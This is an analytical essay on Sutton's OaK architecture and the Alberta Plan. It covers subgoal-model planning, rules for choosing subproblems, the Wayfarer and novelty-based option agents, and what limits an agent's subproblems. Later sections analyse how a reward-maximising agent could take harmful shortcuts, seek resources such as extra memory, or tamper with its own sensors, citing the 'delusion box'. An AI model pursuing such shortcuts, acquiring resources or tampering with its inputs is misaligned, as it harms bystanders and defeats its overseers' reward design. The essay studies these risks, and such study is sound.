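The 2022 grid experiments used a separate feature for each cell, so they did not show how to plan with learned options in a world with too many states to list. Researchers at the University of Alberta, including Kevin Roice, Adam White and Martha White, have worked on this problem with a simpler kind of model.

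The option model in STOMP takes a situation and predicts every feature of the situation in which the option will stop. *Goal-Space Planning with Subgoal Models* (Lo, Roice and colleagues, 2022) uses a model that takes both a situation and a subgoal. It predicts only two numbers, the discounted reward on the way to the subgoal and the probability of getting there, discounted for the time it takes. Each model covers only the area around its subgoal. The agent plans in a much smaller world whose states are the subgoals.

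Suppose the cleaning robot's subgoals are the hall and the dock. In the earlier example, the hall had a value of about 4.3 because the robot could dock. If the kitchen is ten steps from the hall, the kitchen's value by this route is −0.65 + 0.35 × 4.3, or about 0.85.

This route may not be the best one, so the robot uses these values only as hints while it learns its main policy. When it moves from state s to state s′, it adds γv(s′) − v(s) to the reward it learns from, where v is the value from the subgoal plan. A step from the kitchen toward the hall earns a bonus of 0.1, which cancels the cost of the electricity. A step in the wrong direction is penalized by about 0.25. Over a whole run, these bonuses and penalties add up to an amount that depends only on where the robot started, so they can speed up learning without changing which policy is best.

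Lo and colleagues tested the method in a four-room grid and in PinBall, where the agent steers a ball around obstacles and the state consists of the ball's position and velocity. In both, agents with subgoal planning learned much faster than the same agents without it. In PinBall, the planning agents came close to their best performance within about 100 episodes. Both kinds of agent eventually found routes of similar length, so planning again sped up learning but did not improve the final result.

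When the researchers used a neural network to estimate the values in PinBall, the agent at first settled on a poor policy because some hints were ten times as large as the ordinary reward. Limiting the size of the hints fixed the problem. The method still worked with somewhat inaccurate models and imperfect subgoals, but very badly chosen subgoals made learning worse.

*A New View on Planning in Online Reinforcement Learning*, a shorter account of the work by Roice, Panahi and colleagues, acknowledges that they chose the subgoals by hand and trained the models beforehand. It calls discovering subgoals a critical open question. Their work brings the last two stages of FC-STOMP closer to realistic problems, but does not test whether an agent's own subgoals would be good enough to help.

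### Has anyone planned with a learned model?

Sutton told Sequoia Capital that AI can already plan in games and mathematics, where people know the rules and can supply the model. But he said his field had "no instances of learning the model and then planning with the model", though he allowed that there might be an odd counterexample.

Taken literally, the statement is false. MuZero, a Google DeepMind game-playing system introduced in a 2020 paper, searches through possible moves using a learned model. As Roice and colleagues describe it, MuZero compresses its past observations into an internal state and learns to predict rewards, values and policies from there, so it needs no perfect simulator. DreamerV3, from 2023, learns a compressed model of its environment from images and trains its policy on experience the model generates. Sutton's own work also includes counterexamples. His 1991 Dyna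 architecture updates its values with experience generated by a learned model, and the agent in the two-room grid learned five models before it planned with them.

Javed immediately qualified the statement, adding, "At least not with self-discovered abstractions." He said that other researchers learn what will happen in the next second or millisecond, while he and Sutton want more abstract models. With respect to time, the qualified claim is consistent with MuZero and DreamerV3, whose models advance one short step at a time and don't include longer behaviors such as "go and dock". But both systems learn their own compressed descriptions of a situation, which are also abstractions. AgentOWL learns a model of longer behaviors, but it depends on a language model for its subgoals.

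Javed's version is therefore defensible if "abstractions" means behaviors that last many steps and that the agent found without help. This gap is much narrower than the one Sutton described, and it is the one OaK is meant to fill.

### Oak Lab

Oak Lab is working on these problems. According to BetaKit, Sutton said in his announcement that the lab agrees with Keen Technologies, the founders' previous employer, on reinforcement learning and learning from run-time experience, but considers current deep-learning methods "weak and inefficient" and in need of fundamentally new ideas. The lab wants algorithms that learn from each moment as it happens, without storing or replaying data. Its first research post, covered by The Next Web, introduced NetworkIDBD, which concerns the early steps of the Alberta Plan rather than the later steps on options and models.

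The lab's "holy grail" is an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans in real time on 20 watts, about what a human brain uses. Javed told Sequoia Capital that this is impossible with current technology, because just storing a trillion parameters in memory would probably take more than 20 watts. If the agent used every parameter ten times a second, 20 watts would allow two trillionths of a joule per use, including any learning.

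Javed thinks the target may be reachable in five to ten years. Sutton reasoned that if computers double in efficiency every 18 months, they will become about a hundred times more efficient in ten years, so the lab would need an algorithm that could do the job on 2,000 watts today. In five years, computers would improve only tenfold at the same rate, so the algorithm would have to run on 200 watts today. Javed believes the right algorithm could already do the job on less than 2,000 watts, but the lab has not demonstrated one.

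Sutton also expects results to get worse before they get better, and argues that large companies cannot risk such a path because they depend on their current products. He may well be right, but then outsiders could not tell from poor early results whether the approach was failing.

Sutton's hope that a constantly changing mind can stay coherent faces a similar difficulty. He pointed out that a large language model's knowledge stays in order because people correct the model during training and then freeze it. Oak Lab's agent would never be frozen. The experiments with continual backpropagation and subgoal models did not test whether it could stay coherent, because none of those agents maintained a changing collection of options and models.

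### Do language-model agents make OaK unnecessary?

A skeptic could argue that language models have already solved the hardest part in another way. OaK has to find a few useful abstractions among a vast number of useless ones, but human language is already full of abstractions that people have found useful for centuries. A language model can generate a goal such as "recharge before the battery runs out" without any experience of a battery running out.

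In *LAGO* (2026), language-model agents manage their own library of options. A lead agent divides a user's task into parts and assigns each part to an existing helper or a new one. Each helper is a language-model agent with a policy, a stopping rule and a way to check its result. The system also decides which helpers to add to the library, merges duplicates and prunes entries. Much of this resembles the curation that OaK calls for, and LAGO does it without solving continual deep learning.

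Such agents can also adapt without changing their weights on every step, because they can keep notes and their developers can retrain them from time to time. Loss of plasticity may matter little if retraining is only occasional. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues' trend predicts a decline at 9 trillion tokens for a 7-billion-parameter model, and an agent that processed 100 tokens a second would take about 2,900 years to process that many. Its original training would count toward the total, but developers could train a replacement from scratch.

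Sutton replies that a system whose weights stay fixed has stopped learning, whatever its notes contain. He calls language models an amazing scientific breakthrough, but thinks fluent language is only about 20 to 25 percent of intelligence. He also expects them to run short of useful data, because the internet is finite and the world is vastly larger. The percentage is a guess, but the point about data is more substantial. Javed's example of what notes might not be able to do is relearning to walk. People who lose the sense of where their limbs are cannot walk at first, but over two or three years they can learn to walk again by watching their feet.

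Javed also objected to learning from pooled data. The coding tool Cursor updates some of its models with data from many users, and he accepts this as a form of continual learning. But a user who wants to teach the model something specific has to compete with everyone else's data, and Javed would like each person to be able to teach their own copy.

According to the technology news site The Decoder, Sutton also argues that scientific discovery requires a system to generate different options, test them and keep using what works, and that imitation alone is not enough. This argument works against a model that only imitates, but it is much weaker against a language-model agent that proposes many proofs or programs, checks them by computer and saves the successful ones for later use, because that agent does all three.

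The case for OaK is therefore strongest where people have not written down the relevant concepts and the agent has to adapt to its own body or surroundings, as with Javed's drone that flies by echolocation. It is weaker for tasks that people have described at length and whose results a computer can check. Javed thinks his and Sutton's learning algorithms could also train a new language model that keeps learning after release, but he doubts that developers could add them to an existing model, because the network has to learn how to learn from the start.

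## Which subproblems would such an agent set itself?

No agent has yet run the full OaK cycle, and Sutton has given only examples of the subproblems one might set itself. We therefore have to infer the likely answer from the rules that he and his colleagues have proposed for choosing features, and from what existing agents do when they invent their own skills.

### Three rules for choosing features

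The *ranking rule* comes from the Alberta Plan, in which Sutton and colleagues want the agent to rank its features and turn each of the highest-ranked ones into a subtask. They don't say how many.

The *variation rule*, from Sutton and colleagues' 2022 paper on reward-respecting subtasks, is that a feature is generally worth a subtask only if its weight in the value estimate is sometimes high and sometimes low.

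Under the *planning rule*, part of OaK's replacement cycle, the agent keeps a subtask only if the model of the resulting option proves useful in planning.

An agent can apply the ranking and variation rules before it learns an option. The planning rule takes more work, because the agent must learn both the option and its model before it can find out whether they help. The rules also overlap, since the results of planning feed back into the ranking. The Alberta Plan does not include the variation rule, so an OaK agent might choose its subtasks without it.

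### A delivery robot

Suppose a robot delivers parcels from a mailroom to people in two office buildings. It earns 10 for each parcel it hands over and loses 0.1 on each step without a handover. If it breaks down, it earns nothing more. It has five features, each equal to 1 when its description is true and 0 otherwise.

Four of the features have weights that change with the circumstances. A charged battery is worth 9 on a busy morning and 1 in the evening, when most of the work is over. Knowing where the next parcel is adds 6 when the shelves are full and a search would be slow, but only 2 when they are nearly empty. A customer's presence is worth 8 if the robot is carrying their parcel and 0 if it isn't. An open front door is worth 5 when the next delivery is in the other building and 0 when it is upstairs. The fifth feature, "still running", always has a weight of 20.

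The Alberta Plan doesn't specify how to rank the features. Suppose the robot has room for three subtasks and ranks each feature by its average contribution to the value estimate, which is roughly its average weight times the share of time it is on.

| Feature | Average weight | Time on | Contribution | Ranking rule | Variation rule | Planning rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still running | 20 | 100% | 20 | Yes | No | No |
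| Battery charged | 4 | 75% | 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Parcel located | 4 | 50% | 2 | Yes | Yes | If the robot can search the shelves |
| Customer present | 3 | 20% | 0.6 | No | Yes | If the robot can ring a bell |
| Door open | 1 | 30% | 0.3 | No | Yes | If the robot can press the door button |

These numbers are invented, and a different measure would give a different order, but they show how a simple ranking can go wrong. This one puts "still running" first. It leaves out "customer present" because customers are rarely in sight, even though the robot can't deliver anything without one.

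Whether the planning rule keeps a subtask depends on what the robot can do. Suppose the robot is outside an office with a parcel, and its state will have a value of 30 once the customer appears. Leaving to make another delivery first is worth 22. If the robot can ring a bell that brings the customer in five steps, then at a discount rate of 0.99 the option of getting the customer to appear is worth −0.49 + 0.951 × 30, or about 28. The planner chooses that option, and the agent keeps the subtask. Without a bell, the robot has to wait for the customer to come by. If that takes 60 steps, the option is worth only about 12, and the robot does better to leave.

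But the robot doesn't need complete control over a feature. If the customer usually comes by within 20 steps, waiting is worth almost 23, so even an option of standing still can be useful in planning.

The variation rule could also reject useful subtasks when an agent constructs good features. Suppose the robot constructs a better feature, "customer present while I have their parcel". The weight of this feature settles at 8, and the weight of plain "customer present" falls to 0. Neither weight varies any more, so the rule would reject both features, although the robot still has to find its customers. An agent in a world much larger than itself will never have features good enough to make all its weights constant, but it still seems safer to use the rule as a guide than as a strict test.

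### Why "still running" gets no subtask

Because the weight of "still running" never changes, there is no stopping bonus, and its subtask would just be the main task again.

Suppose instead that the weight rises to 25 in the busy weeks before Christmas and then returns to 20. The bonus is now 5, but the robot gets it wherever it stops, so it has no reason to go anywhere in particular. Each step would shrink the bonus, to 4.95 after one and 4.90 after two. If the robot's value estimates are accurate, the best option stops after a single move. The option's model then adds nothing to the model of that move, and the planning rule removes it.

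The robot's main policy can still protect it from breaking down. Suppose there are two ways to reach a customer, and arriving safely is worth 30. The stairs are ten steps shorter than the ramp, but the robot falls on them and breaks one time in five. Taking the stairs is worth 0.8 × 30 = 24, and taking the ramp is worth about 26, so the robot takes the ramp without needing a subtask about survival.

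A breakdown also lowers the robot's score in its other subtasks. In the 2022 paper, every feature becomes 0 when an episode ends, and an option that is still running then gets no stopping value. A docking option that risked the stairs would therefore score badly.

The variation rule excludes survival as a general subproblem, but the specific conditions that survival depends on could still become subtasks. For example, a cool motor matters little on a flat floor but a great deal at the bottom of a steep ramp, so the weight of "motor cool" would vary.

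### What the subproblems would be about

The rules favor features whose worth depends on circumstances and whose options have predictable results. Such features probably fall into five groups: places and access, resources, the states of objects, the states of other agents, and information. This grouping is inferred from the rules and is not Sutton's.

Some subproblems would involve reaching a place or gaining access, such as getting to an open door, an available elevator or the far side of a courtyard. The value of a place nearly always varies because it depends on where the agent needs to go next. The STOMP experiments used only subtasks of this kind. Another example is taking an airplane from one city to another, which Sutton used to illustrate high-level knowledge in his interview with Sequoia Capital.

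Resources such as battery charge, spare parts or storage space are most valuable when they are scarce and the agent has a lot to do. They can also help with many different tasks, which should raise them in the ranking. In the same interview, Sutton admired squirrels for getting into a bird feeder whatever obstacles people put in the way. For a squirrel, food is the resource, and each new obstacle creates a new problem of how to reach the food.

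The states of objects would matter to the delivery robot, such as whether a parcel is on its cart or a label faces its camera. Similarly, for the baby in Sutton's MIT video, the feature would be the toy's sound, and the option would be whatever the baby does to produce it.

The states of other agents include whether a customer is present, is paying attention or has agreed to sign for a parcel. The Alberta Plan treats other agents as part of the environment, and all three rules treat a feature that describes a person the same way as one that describes a door. Other people's states can greatly affect reward. Sutton told his interviewers that he cared what was going on in their minds because he had talked to them about investing that day. He was arguing that no simulation could provide such knowledge, but what other people are thinking is also something an agent would want to influence.

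A less obvious group of subproblems involves gaining information. "Parcel located" describes what the robot knows, and it can become true without anything in the mailroom moving. The agent can have such features because its state summarizes its past. Sutton and colleagues expect new features to include older signals and traces of them, and they don't expect a single observation to reveal everything about the environment. The subtask of attaining "parcel located" would be a search. The robot would learn it for the same reason it learns to recharge, because knowing where the parcel is has led to more reward.

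Some of Sutton's examples are too broad for a single feature to capture. According to The Tech, he also talked at MIT about learning to play soccer, ride a bike and use a foreign language. A bike rider could have a feature for being balanced, but a speaker never finishes learning a language. An OaK agent would presumably need thousands of smaller subtasks, such as getting someone to pass the salt, and would have to build more abstract features from the results.

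The baby's toy also fits the rules less well than it seems to. If the sound has no effect on the baby's reward, its weight stays at zero and the variation rule excludes it. An OaK agent might still try it, because when a subtask fails, the Alberta Plan has the agent move on to a feature that has never had a subtask. But Sutton described play as a core part of intelligence, found in all types of animals, and the 2022 rules give an agent little reason to play with something that has never affected its reward. Agents that choose skills without using the reward are more like the baby in this respect.

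### Wayfarer and slow features

One such agent is Wayfarer, Lintunen and Machado's eigenoption agent, which plays Atari games from screen images. Its options come from features that change slowly as the agent plays. In a game with many rooms, the player's position changes all the time, but the player rarely moves to another room. A feature that changes as slowly as possible will therefore tend to separate parts of the game that are hard to travel between.

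Wayfarer trains three neural networks at once, from a single stream of play:

- The representation network learns six features that vary slowly and differ from one another. One is constant, which leaves five.
- The skill network learns two options for each of the five, one to raise the feature and one to lower it. If a feature rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the first option earns 0.3 and the second loses 0.3.
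- The main network learns from the game's points when to use each of the ten options and when to use one of the 18 basic controller actions.

The points are not used to define the options and affect them only indirectly, because the main network's choices determine what the agent experiences, and the other two networks learn from that experience. Once an option starts, it has a 20% chance of stopping at each step, so it lasts five steps on average.

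Slow features can mislead an agent, because many slow things are beyond its control. In Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a road, an early version of the slowest feature followed the two slowest cars, so an option based on it would have earned reward for the cars' movement. Lintunen and Machado therefore also train the representation network to predict the agent's action from two screens a few steps apart. This favors information about things the agent influences, and in Freeway the slowest feature then followed the player's position.

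They tested Wayfarer on ten games that researchers had chosen because progress on them had been slow. Each run lasted 200 million frames, or about 39 days of play. The table compares it with DreamerV3 and with the better of Rainbow and IQN, two established agents that learn neither options nor a model. The scores are medians across runs.

| Game | Human | Better of Rainbow and IQN | DreamerV3 | Wayfarer |
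|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 16,927 | 18,866 | 33,864 | 5,168 |
| Freeway | 29.6 | 34.0 | 33.5 | 33.7 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 4,753 | 0 | 2,524 | 5,108 |
| Pitfall! | 6,464 | 0 | −0.1 | −2.5 |
| Pong | 14.6 | 21.0 | 20.5 | 20.1 |
| Private Eye | 69,571 | 172 | 39,990 | 40,468 |
| Skiing | −4,337 | −14,734 | −29,924 | −29,730 |
| Solaris | 12,327 | 2,111 | 5,859 | 1,870 |
| Surround | 6.5 | 9.1 | 9.5 | 7.1 |
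| Venture | 1,188 | 692 | 0 | 1,625 |

Wayfarer's overall median score was 0.69 and its mean was 0.54, on a scale where random play scores 0 and the human reference scores 1. It beat Rainbow and IQN overall and roughly matched DreamerV3, which collects experience from several copies of a game at once. But its results were very uneven across games. It did far better than Rainbow and IQN in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, but in Beam Rider it scored less than a third as much as either, and in Skiing it did worse than random play, which scores about −17,100.

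To see what the options had learned, Lintunen and Machado let them run without stopping. In Private Eye, a detective game, one option found its way through streets, parks and secret passages for almost two minutes. After 6% of the training, it could reach the gun, an important item that takes about 600 correct decisions to get with basic actions. The option reached the gun while pushing one slow feature in one direction, although nobody had given Wayfarer a subproblem about a gun.

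In Pitfall!, the agent learned one option that crossed a deadly puddle, another that jumped over holes and climbed out when it fell in, and a third that traveled underground. Despite these skills, it never achieved a positive score.

The options also worked in places the agent had never been. Lintunen and Machado took two options from early in Montezuma's Revenge, when the agent had seen only the first room. One moved right and went down ladders, and the other moved left and used ropes. Each did the same in unfamiliar rooms and avoided the skulls that kill the player.

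Of the five groups, Wayfarer mainly pursues places and access. Objects matter to it when they let it reach other places. In Montezuma's Revenge, its features responded strongly to keys, doors and laser gates, which affect whether the player can move on.

The delivery robot would probably get similar skills from this method. It might learn one option for going toward the other building and another for coming back, and it would open the front door as part of the trip. It would be less likely to learn an option for making a customer appear, because customers come and go quickly.

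An OaK option learns to stop where a feature is high while collecting reward, whereas a Wayfarer option learns only to keep changing a feature and stops at random. Unlike OaK, Wayfarer fixes the number of options at ten, so the agent never has to decide which features get one. The options still change as the features do, and the main network can ignore an option but not delete it.

### Subgoals from a spike in novelty

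Bagaria and colleagues start from moments when something unusual happens. They compare their agent to a child who makes something interesting happen while playing, practices until it is easy, then gets bored and moves on. This child resembles Sutton's baby, but their agent also works out which part of the event was interesting.

A neural network estimates the novelty of each situation as roughly 1/√N, where N is the number of times the agent has seen something similar, so the estimate falls from 1 on the first visit to 0.1 on the hundredth. When the estimate rises more than one standard deviation above its running average, the agent compares the most novel moment with less novel ones from around the same time.

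Suppose the delivery robot sees the front door open for the first time, and its novelty estimate rises from 0.2 to 0.9 within a minute. The robot takes its image of the scene and replaces one object at a time with its earlier version. Replacing the open door with the closed one lowers the estimate to 0.3, so the door accounts for most of the novelty. Replacing the view from the window lowers it only to 0.89. The robot's new subgoal is therefore to see the door open again, regardless of the view from the window.

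The researchers used this substitution method in two simple environments: a set of rooms with a locked door, and a grid in which a taxi collects a passenger. Montezuma's Revenge was too complex for this method, so they used a pretrained image model to divide the screen into objects and estimated how much each object contributed to the novelty.

The agent then learns an option for each subgoal, with a reward of 1 for reaching it and 0 otherwise. An option ends after 50 or 100 steps, depending on the environment, if it hasn't reached the subgoal. The agent chooses among its options based on how promising each subgoal is as a starting point for exploration and any reward it expects afterward.

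In all three environments, this agent ended with higher scores than agents without options and an agent whose subgoals required it to recreate the whole image. The whole-image agent rarely reached its subgoals, so it had less chance to discover new ones. To remove this disadvantage, the researchers gave both agents the same novel moments from Montezuma's Revenge to practice. The agent that had to match the whole image scored 0, and the one that matched selected features scored about 1,100. This is good evidence that performance depends on how much of a situation a subgoal includes.

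Many of the subgoals involved getting to a place, such as entering a particular room or reaching a certain part of the screen. Others combined objects with places, such as holding the sword near the skulls, or being in one room while the key was in the hallway. A typical subgoal in Montezuma's Revenge matched about 71 states. Some were oddly specific, such as picking up the key with exactly one life left, and some involved moving enemies the agent couldn't control. The number of options grew quickly and then leveled off at around 200.

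Novelty and value would lead the delivery robot to different subproblems. A novelty-seeking robot would practice opening the door because it had never seen it open. Once open doors were familiar, the robot would set no new subgoals for them, but it would keep the option it had learned. An OaK robot would need some evidence that open doors affected its reward before it practiced opening them, and it would drop the option if it never used it in planning. Unlike an OaK agent, Bagaria and colleagues' agent doesn't plan with models of its options, though they suggest this as a next step.

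### Two objections to OaK's way of choosing

Lintunen and Machado object that methods based on reward have no signal to use when reward is rare. They direct this at older methods such as the option-critic, but it also applies to OaK's rules. Suppose the delivery robot isn't penalized for using electricity and has never delivered a parcel. It has received no reward, so the weights of all its features are zero and none of the weights varies. Planning can't favor any option, because no situation looks better than any other. Machado also co-wrote the 2022 paper on reward-respecting subtasks, so the objection comes partly from within this line of research.

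The subtask formula can work before the agent has found any positive reward. The agent in the two-room grid learned its hallway option that way, using a bonus weight the researchers had chosen. An agent could instead give each new feature a small positive bonus weight by default until it has evidence of the feature's worth. It would practice attaining the feature while still avoiding any penalties it met. Sutton and colleagues did not propose or test such a default, and it would not help the agent choose among new features, because they would all look equally attractive.

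The rest of the reply is that reward-respecting subtasks are meant for planning, and an agent can explore in other ways. It could use slow features or novelty to select its early subtasks, then rely more on variation and planning once it had found reward. Wayfarer's results are consistent with this approach. Its largest gains came where reward was hard to find, and it did badly in Beam Rider, where ordinary agents score well without options. But the agents in that comparison also differ in other ways, and nobody has tested the combination with reward-respecting subtasks.

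Bagaria and colleagues object that STOMP assumes somebody has already divided the world into separate features, and then treats each one as a goal. For an agent that sees only pixels, dividing the world into features may be most of the problem.

This is a fair description of the 2022 experiments, which had a ready-made feature for every cell. It is out of date for OaK, because FC-STOMP starts by constructing features and only the highest-ranked ones get subtasks.

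Bagaria and colleagues' agent also gets help with its features from standard image-processing software or a pretrained model. They acknowledge that these tools favor whole objects. Such an agent would probably find "door open" easily and have more trouble with "parcel located", which doesn't appear on the screen as an object.

Their objection still has some force, because a hidden unit may not correspond to anything worth attaining. Bagaria and colleagues note that networks tend to mix different factors. One unit in the delivery robot's network might respond partly to an open door, partly to afternoon light and partly to the carpet's color. The robot could spend weeks learning to make that unit respond strongly, and discover only through planning that doing so rarely helps it deliver a parcel.

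## Does the design limit the scope of those subproblems?

The design limits how many subproblems an agent can work on at once, and it makes some of them too costly to be worthwhile. It does not put any subject or method off limits. "Scope" can mean five different things here, and the design treats them differently:

- *Content* is what a subproblem is about, such as an open door.
- *Duration* is how long the agent may spend on it.
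- *Means* are what the agent may do along the way.
- *Number* is how many subproblems the agent may have.
- *Resources* are what it may use up, both internally (memory and computing time) and externally (electricity, or other people's time).

An office manager could limit the delivery robot in all five ways by telling it to leave the fire doors alone, give up after ten minutes, never push past people, practice at most three skills at a time and use no more than a tenth of its battery on practice. An OaK agent gets no such instructions, so any limits would have to come from its reward, stopping rule, planning, memory or features.

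### Reward puts a price on harmful means

A reward-respecting subtask discourages the agent from reaching the subgoal in ways that lose reward, because any reward lost along the way lowers the agent's score. How strongly it discourages them depends on the stopping value.

Suppose the delivery robot is learning to reach the open front door of the other building. It can cross a flower bed, which takes m steps and costs a discounted total of C in penalties, or follow the path, which takes n steps and costs nothing. Both routes end in the same place, with a stopping value of z. At a discount rate of 0.99, the definition of a general value function gives these scores:

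Flower bed: 0.99ᵐ⁻¹z − C

Path: 0.99ⁿ⁻¹z

The robot does better to cross the flower bed when

z(0.99ᵐ⁻¹ − 0.99ⁿ⁻¹) > C

The left side is what the robot gains by arriving early. With the invented values m = 8, n = 12 and C = 3, arriving four steps earlier is worth about 0.037z, so the robot switches to the flower bed when z exceeds about 82. Sutton and colleagues saw a similar switch in the two-room grid when they raised the bonus weight to 100.

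| Situation | Stopping value at which the robot crosses the flower bed |
|---|---|
| The values above | 82 |
| Each step also costs 0.1 | 72 |
| The path takes 100 steps instead of 12 | 5.3 |
| A 1% risk of a discounted penalty of 300 replaces the certain penalty of 3 | 82 |
| The reward includes no penalty for crossing | Any value above 0 |

The same penalty can therefore give strong protection in one place and very little in another. If avoiding a harm requires a long detour, a modest stopping value can outweigh the penalty. A small risk of a serious harm counts the same as a certain minor one, because the agent maximizes an average. If the reward leaves a harm out, saving a single step is enough reason for the agent to cause it.

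A designer can raise the penalty for crossing the flower bed. If the reward is never more than 1 per step, no situation can have a true value above 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, so saving four steps on this trip can't gain more than about 3.7. A penalty of 4 would keep the robot off the flower bed, as long as its estimates and bonus weights stay within the range of true values. But the designer would have to anticipate the harm and make the penalty large enough to cover longer detours.

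The planner applies almost the same threshold for crossing the flower bed, but to the door's ordinary value instead of its stopping value. It also discounts that value for one more step, which makes the threshold about 82.5. If the door has an ordinary value of 30 and a stopping value of 90, the robot learns an option that crosses the flower bed, but the planner chooses the path. If the ordinary value rises to 90, the planner also chooses the flower bed.

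### Rules that a reward cannot express

Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that maximizing a single reward can capture any goal. If he is right, a suitable reward could also express a limit on means. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) proved that, under four assumptions, a reward of the usual kind can represent a goal if and only if the preferences behind the goal satisfy five axioms.

One axiom, independence, requires that a preference between two plans stay the same when each is mixed with a third plan in the same proportion. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) points out that goals with a minimum standard can break this axiom. Suppose the robot must earn as much as it can while damaging at most 0.1 plants per trip on average. The flower bed earns 10 and damages 0.2 plants on average, while the path earns 5 and damages none. Under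 this rule, the path is better because the flower bed exceeds the limit.

Now the robot tosses a coin before each trip and stays at home if it lands tails. The flower-bed plan earns 5 and damages 0.1 plants on average, which is within the limit. The path plan earns 2.5, so the flower-bed plan is now better under the rule. An agent that maximizes average reward could never reverse its preference like this, because the coin halves the difference between the two plans without changing its sign. So no reward can reproduce the rule exactly.

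The example shows that a limit is different from a penalty, although the coin makes the rule look rather foolish and few people would want a robot that exploits it. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes a related point about goals that cannot be measured on the same scale. A single reward puts everything on one scale, so enough parcels will always make up for a damaged plant or an injured person. The paper recommends being open to other ways of describing an agent's goals.

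*A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) offers one such alternative for options. Its options maximize the probability of reaching a goal without violating a constraint. If crossing the flower bed violates the constraint, that route scores zero, however valuable the destination. An option with no chance of success stops immediately, and the agent can delete it.

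Even this does not rule out every risk. A violation and an ordinary failure receive the same score, so an option that succeeds 90% of the time and violates the constraint 10% of the time beats one that succeeds 80% of the time and otherwise never reaches the goal. This scoring would still rule out options that are certain to cause harm, which a reward-respecting subtask allows when the stopping value is high enough.

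### How long can a subproblem last?

The stopping rule has no time limit, so a robot waiting for a customer who has left the company will wait until its estimate of the value of waiting falls. A fixed limit like the one Bagaria and colleagues used would be easy to add.

Discounting makes long subproblems less attractive. At a discount rate of 0.99, the agent's horizon is roughly 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 steps. A result 100 steps away keeps about 37% of its value, and a result 500 steps away keeps less than 1%. If each step lasts a tenth of a second, the horizon is ten seconds, which would rule out most useful errands. A designer would therefore probably choose a rate much closer to 1.

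The horizon is also not a strict cutoff. A situation worth a million is still worth about 43 from a thousand steps away, so a large enough result can justify a very long project.

In any case, the Alberta Plan moves away from discounting. In steps 5 to 7, Sutton and colleagues plan to develop prediction, control and planning for *average reward*, where the agent tries to earn as much as possible per step over the long run. Time then has an opportunity cost. If the robot normally earns r̄ per step, it rates an option by

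reward collected − r̄ × number of steps + value of the situation at the end

The agent therefore has to learn how long its options last. *Non-asymptotic Convergence of Average-reward Q-learning with Options* (2026) describes algorithms that estimate these durations, called holding times, along with rewards and values.

Under average reward, very long projects can be worthwhile if the robot would earn little doing something else. A project of 2,000 steps has to bring in more than 1,000 if the robot normally earns 0.5 per step, but only more than 20 if it normally earns 0.01.

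The price of harmful means changes too. If the subtask uses the same accounting, both routes to the front door end with the same stopping value, which cancels out. The robot crosses the flower bed when

(n − m)r̄ > C

With the earlier numbers, this happens when the robot normally earns more than 0.75 per step. Only a busy robot would take the shortcut, regardless of the bonus weight, though the weight would still affect whether the robot set out for the door at all. The Alberta Plan gives no formula for the stopping bonus under average reward, so this calculation is only one way the design could work.

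An agent that reconsiders on every step, as in the 2022 grid tests, can drop an option as soon as something else looks better. This prevents long commitments, but the agent can still keep choosing the same option step after step. It could also spend months on a series of short subproblems.

### What does planning filter out?

An option affects the robot's plans only where its model gives the highest backed-up value, and OaK eventually deletes options that never help. These rules limit the content of the subproblems, since the robot should give up those unrelated to its reward. But the rules keep options that are useful for earning reward, and these can include harmful ones.

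The filter also depends on the accuracy of the robot's values and models. Suppose the robot learned its model of an option for crossing the courtyard at night, when nobody was there. The model predicts a reward of −0.5, but during the day the robot bumps into people and the true reward is −5. The option looks better than the next-best choice by 2, so the planner selects it. With a step size of 0.1, each daytime crossing corrects a tenth of the remaining error, so it takes six crossings before the planner stops selecting the option. A feature for daylight could help the robot tell the two situations apart, but the robot would still have to learn from some bad crossings.

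Maximization bias adds to the problem when there are many options, because the planner tends to select the ones whose downsides the agent has underestimated.

Exploration is a bigger gap, because the robot has to gather experience before planning can judge an option. Random wandering does no harm in a simulated grid, but a robot that practices opening doors will affect the people behind them even if the planner later rejects the option. The Alberta Plan's ninth step is titled "Search control and exploration", but its description covers only search control, which concerns the situations the agent thinks about, and not what the agent may try in the world.

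### Number and internal resources

The firmest limit is on the number of subproblems an agent can have at one time. Features, options and models all take memory and computing power, and the Alberta Plan notes that computing power is "never infinite".

Over its lifetime, however, an agent can work on many more subproblems than it has room for at once, because replacing old ones frees space for new ones. If the delivery robot has room for three subtasks and replaces one a day, it will have worked on about 3,650 after ten years.

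Better hardware also raises the limit, though perhaps slowly. If every feature has an option and every option has a linear model, the memory for the models grows with the cube of the number of features. A hundred times as much memory would then allow only about 4.6 times as many features. Other kinds of model could be more compact.

None of this restricts what the subproblems are about. A shortage of memory would force an agent to be selective, but it would select for usefulness to the main task, so an agent with room for only one subproblem could still choose a harmful one.

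Limits on an agent's internal resources don't limit its use of external ones either. A small program can use a lot of electricity or take up a lot of people's time. The robot takes this into account only if it reduces the robot's reward, either directly or by taking time it could have used to get more. Getting a scarce resource can even become a subproblem. If an agent's actions could get it more memory, and more memory led to more reward, "memory available" would be a natural feature for it to try to attain.

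### Do the features limit the content?

At any given moment, an agent's features limit the subproblems it can pose. If none of its features has anything to do with doors, it can't pose a subproblem about doors.

FC-STOMP removes this limit by constructing new features. Even five on/off features make possible 2³², or about 4.3 billion, new ones, because they have 32 possible combinations of values and a new feature can be on or off for each. The Alberta Plan also lets features depend on earlier signals, which allows many more.

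Sutton wants this freedom, and The Tech described "open-ended abstraction" as a central goal of OaK.

The agent's sensors and memory do set an outer limit, because a feature can only reflect information that reaches the agent. A robot without a microphone can't hear how much noise it makes, but it might learn that people close their doors when it drives fast and construct a feature that predicts this. The limit therefore rules out few subjects with certainty, though the robot may have a poor understanding of those it can learn about only from indirect evidence.

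### Raising a feature without changing the world

A feature is a number inside the agent. "Customer present" is useful because it usually rises when a customer appears, but the subtask is to make the number high. If the robot can do that by altering its camera, it can solve the subtask without a customer.

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau studied an extreme version of this problem. They imagined a *delusion box*, which lets an agent rewrite its observations before receiving them. They considered four idealized agents with unlimited computing power. One tries to maximize reward, one to reach a goal, one to predict its observations correctly and one to gain knowledge.

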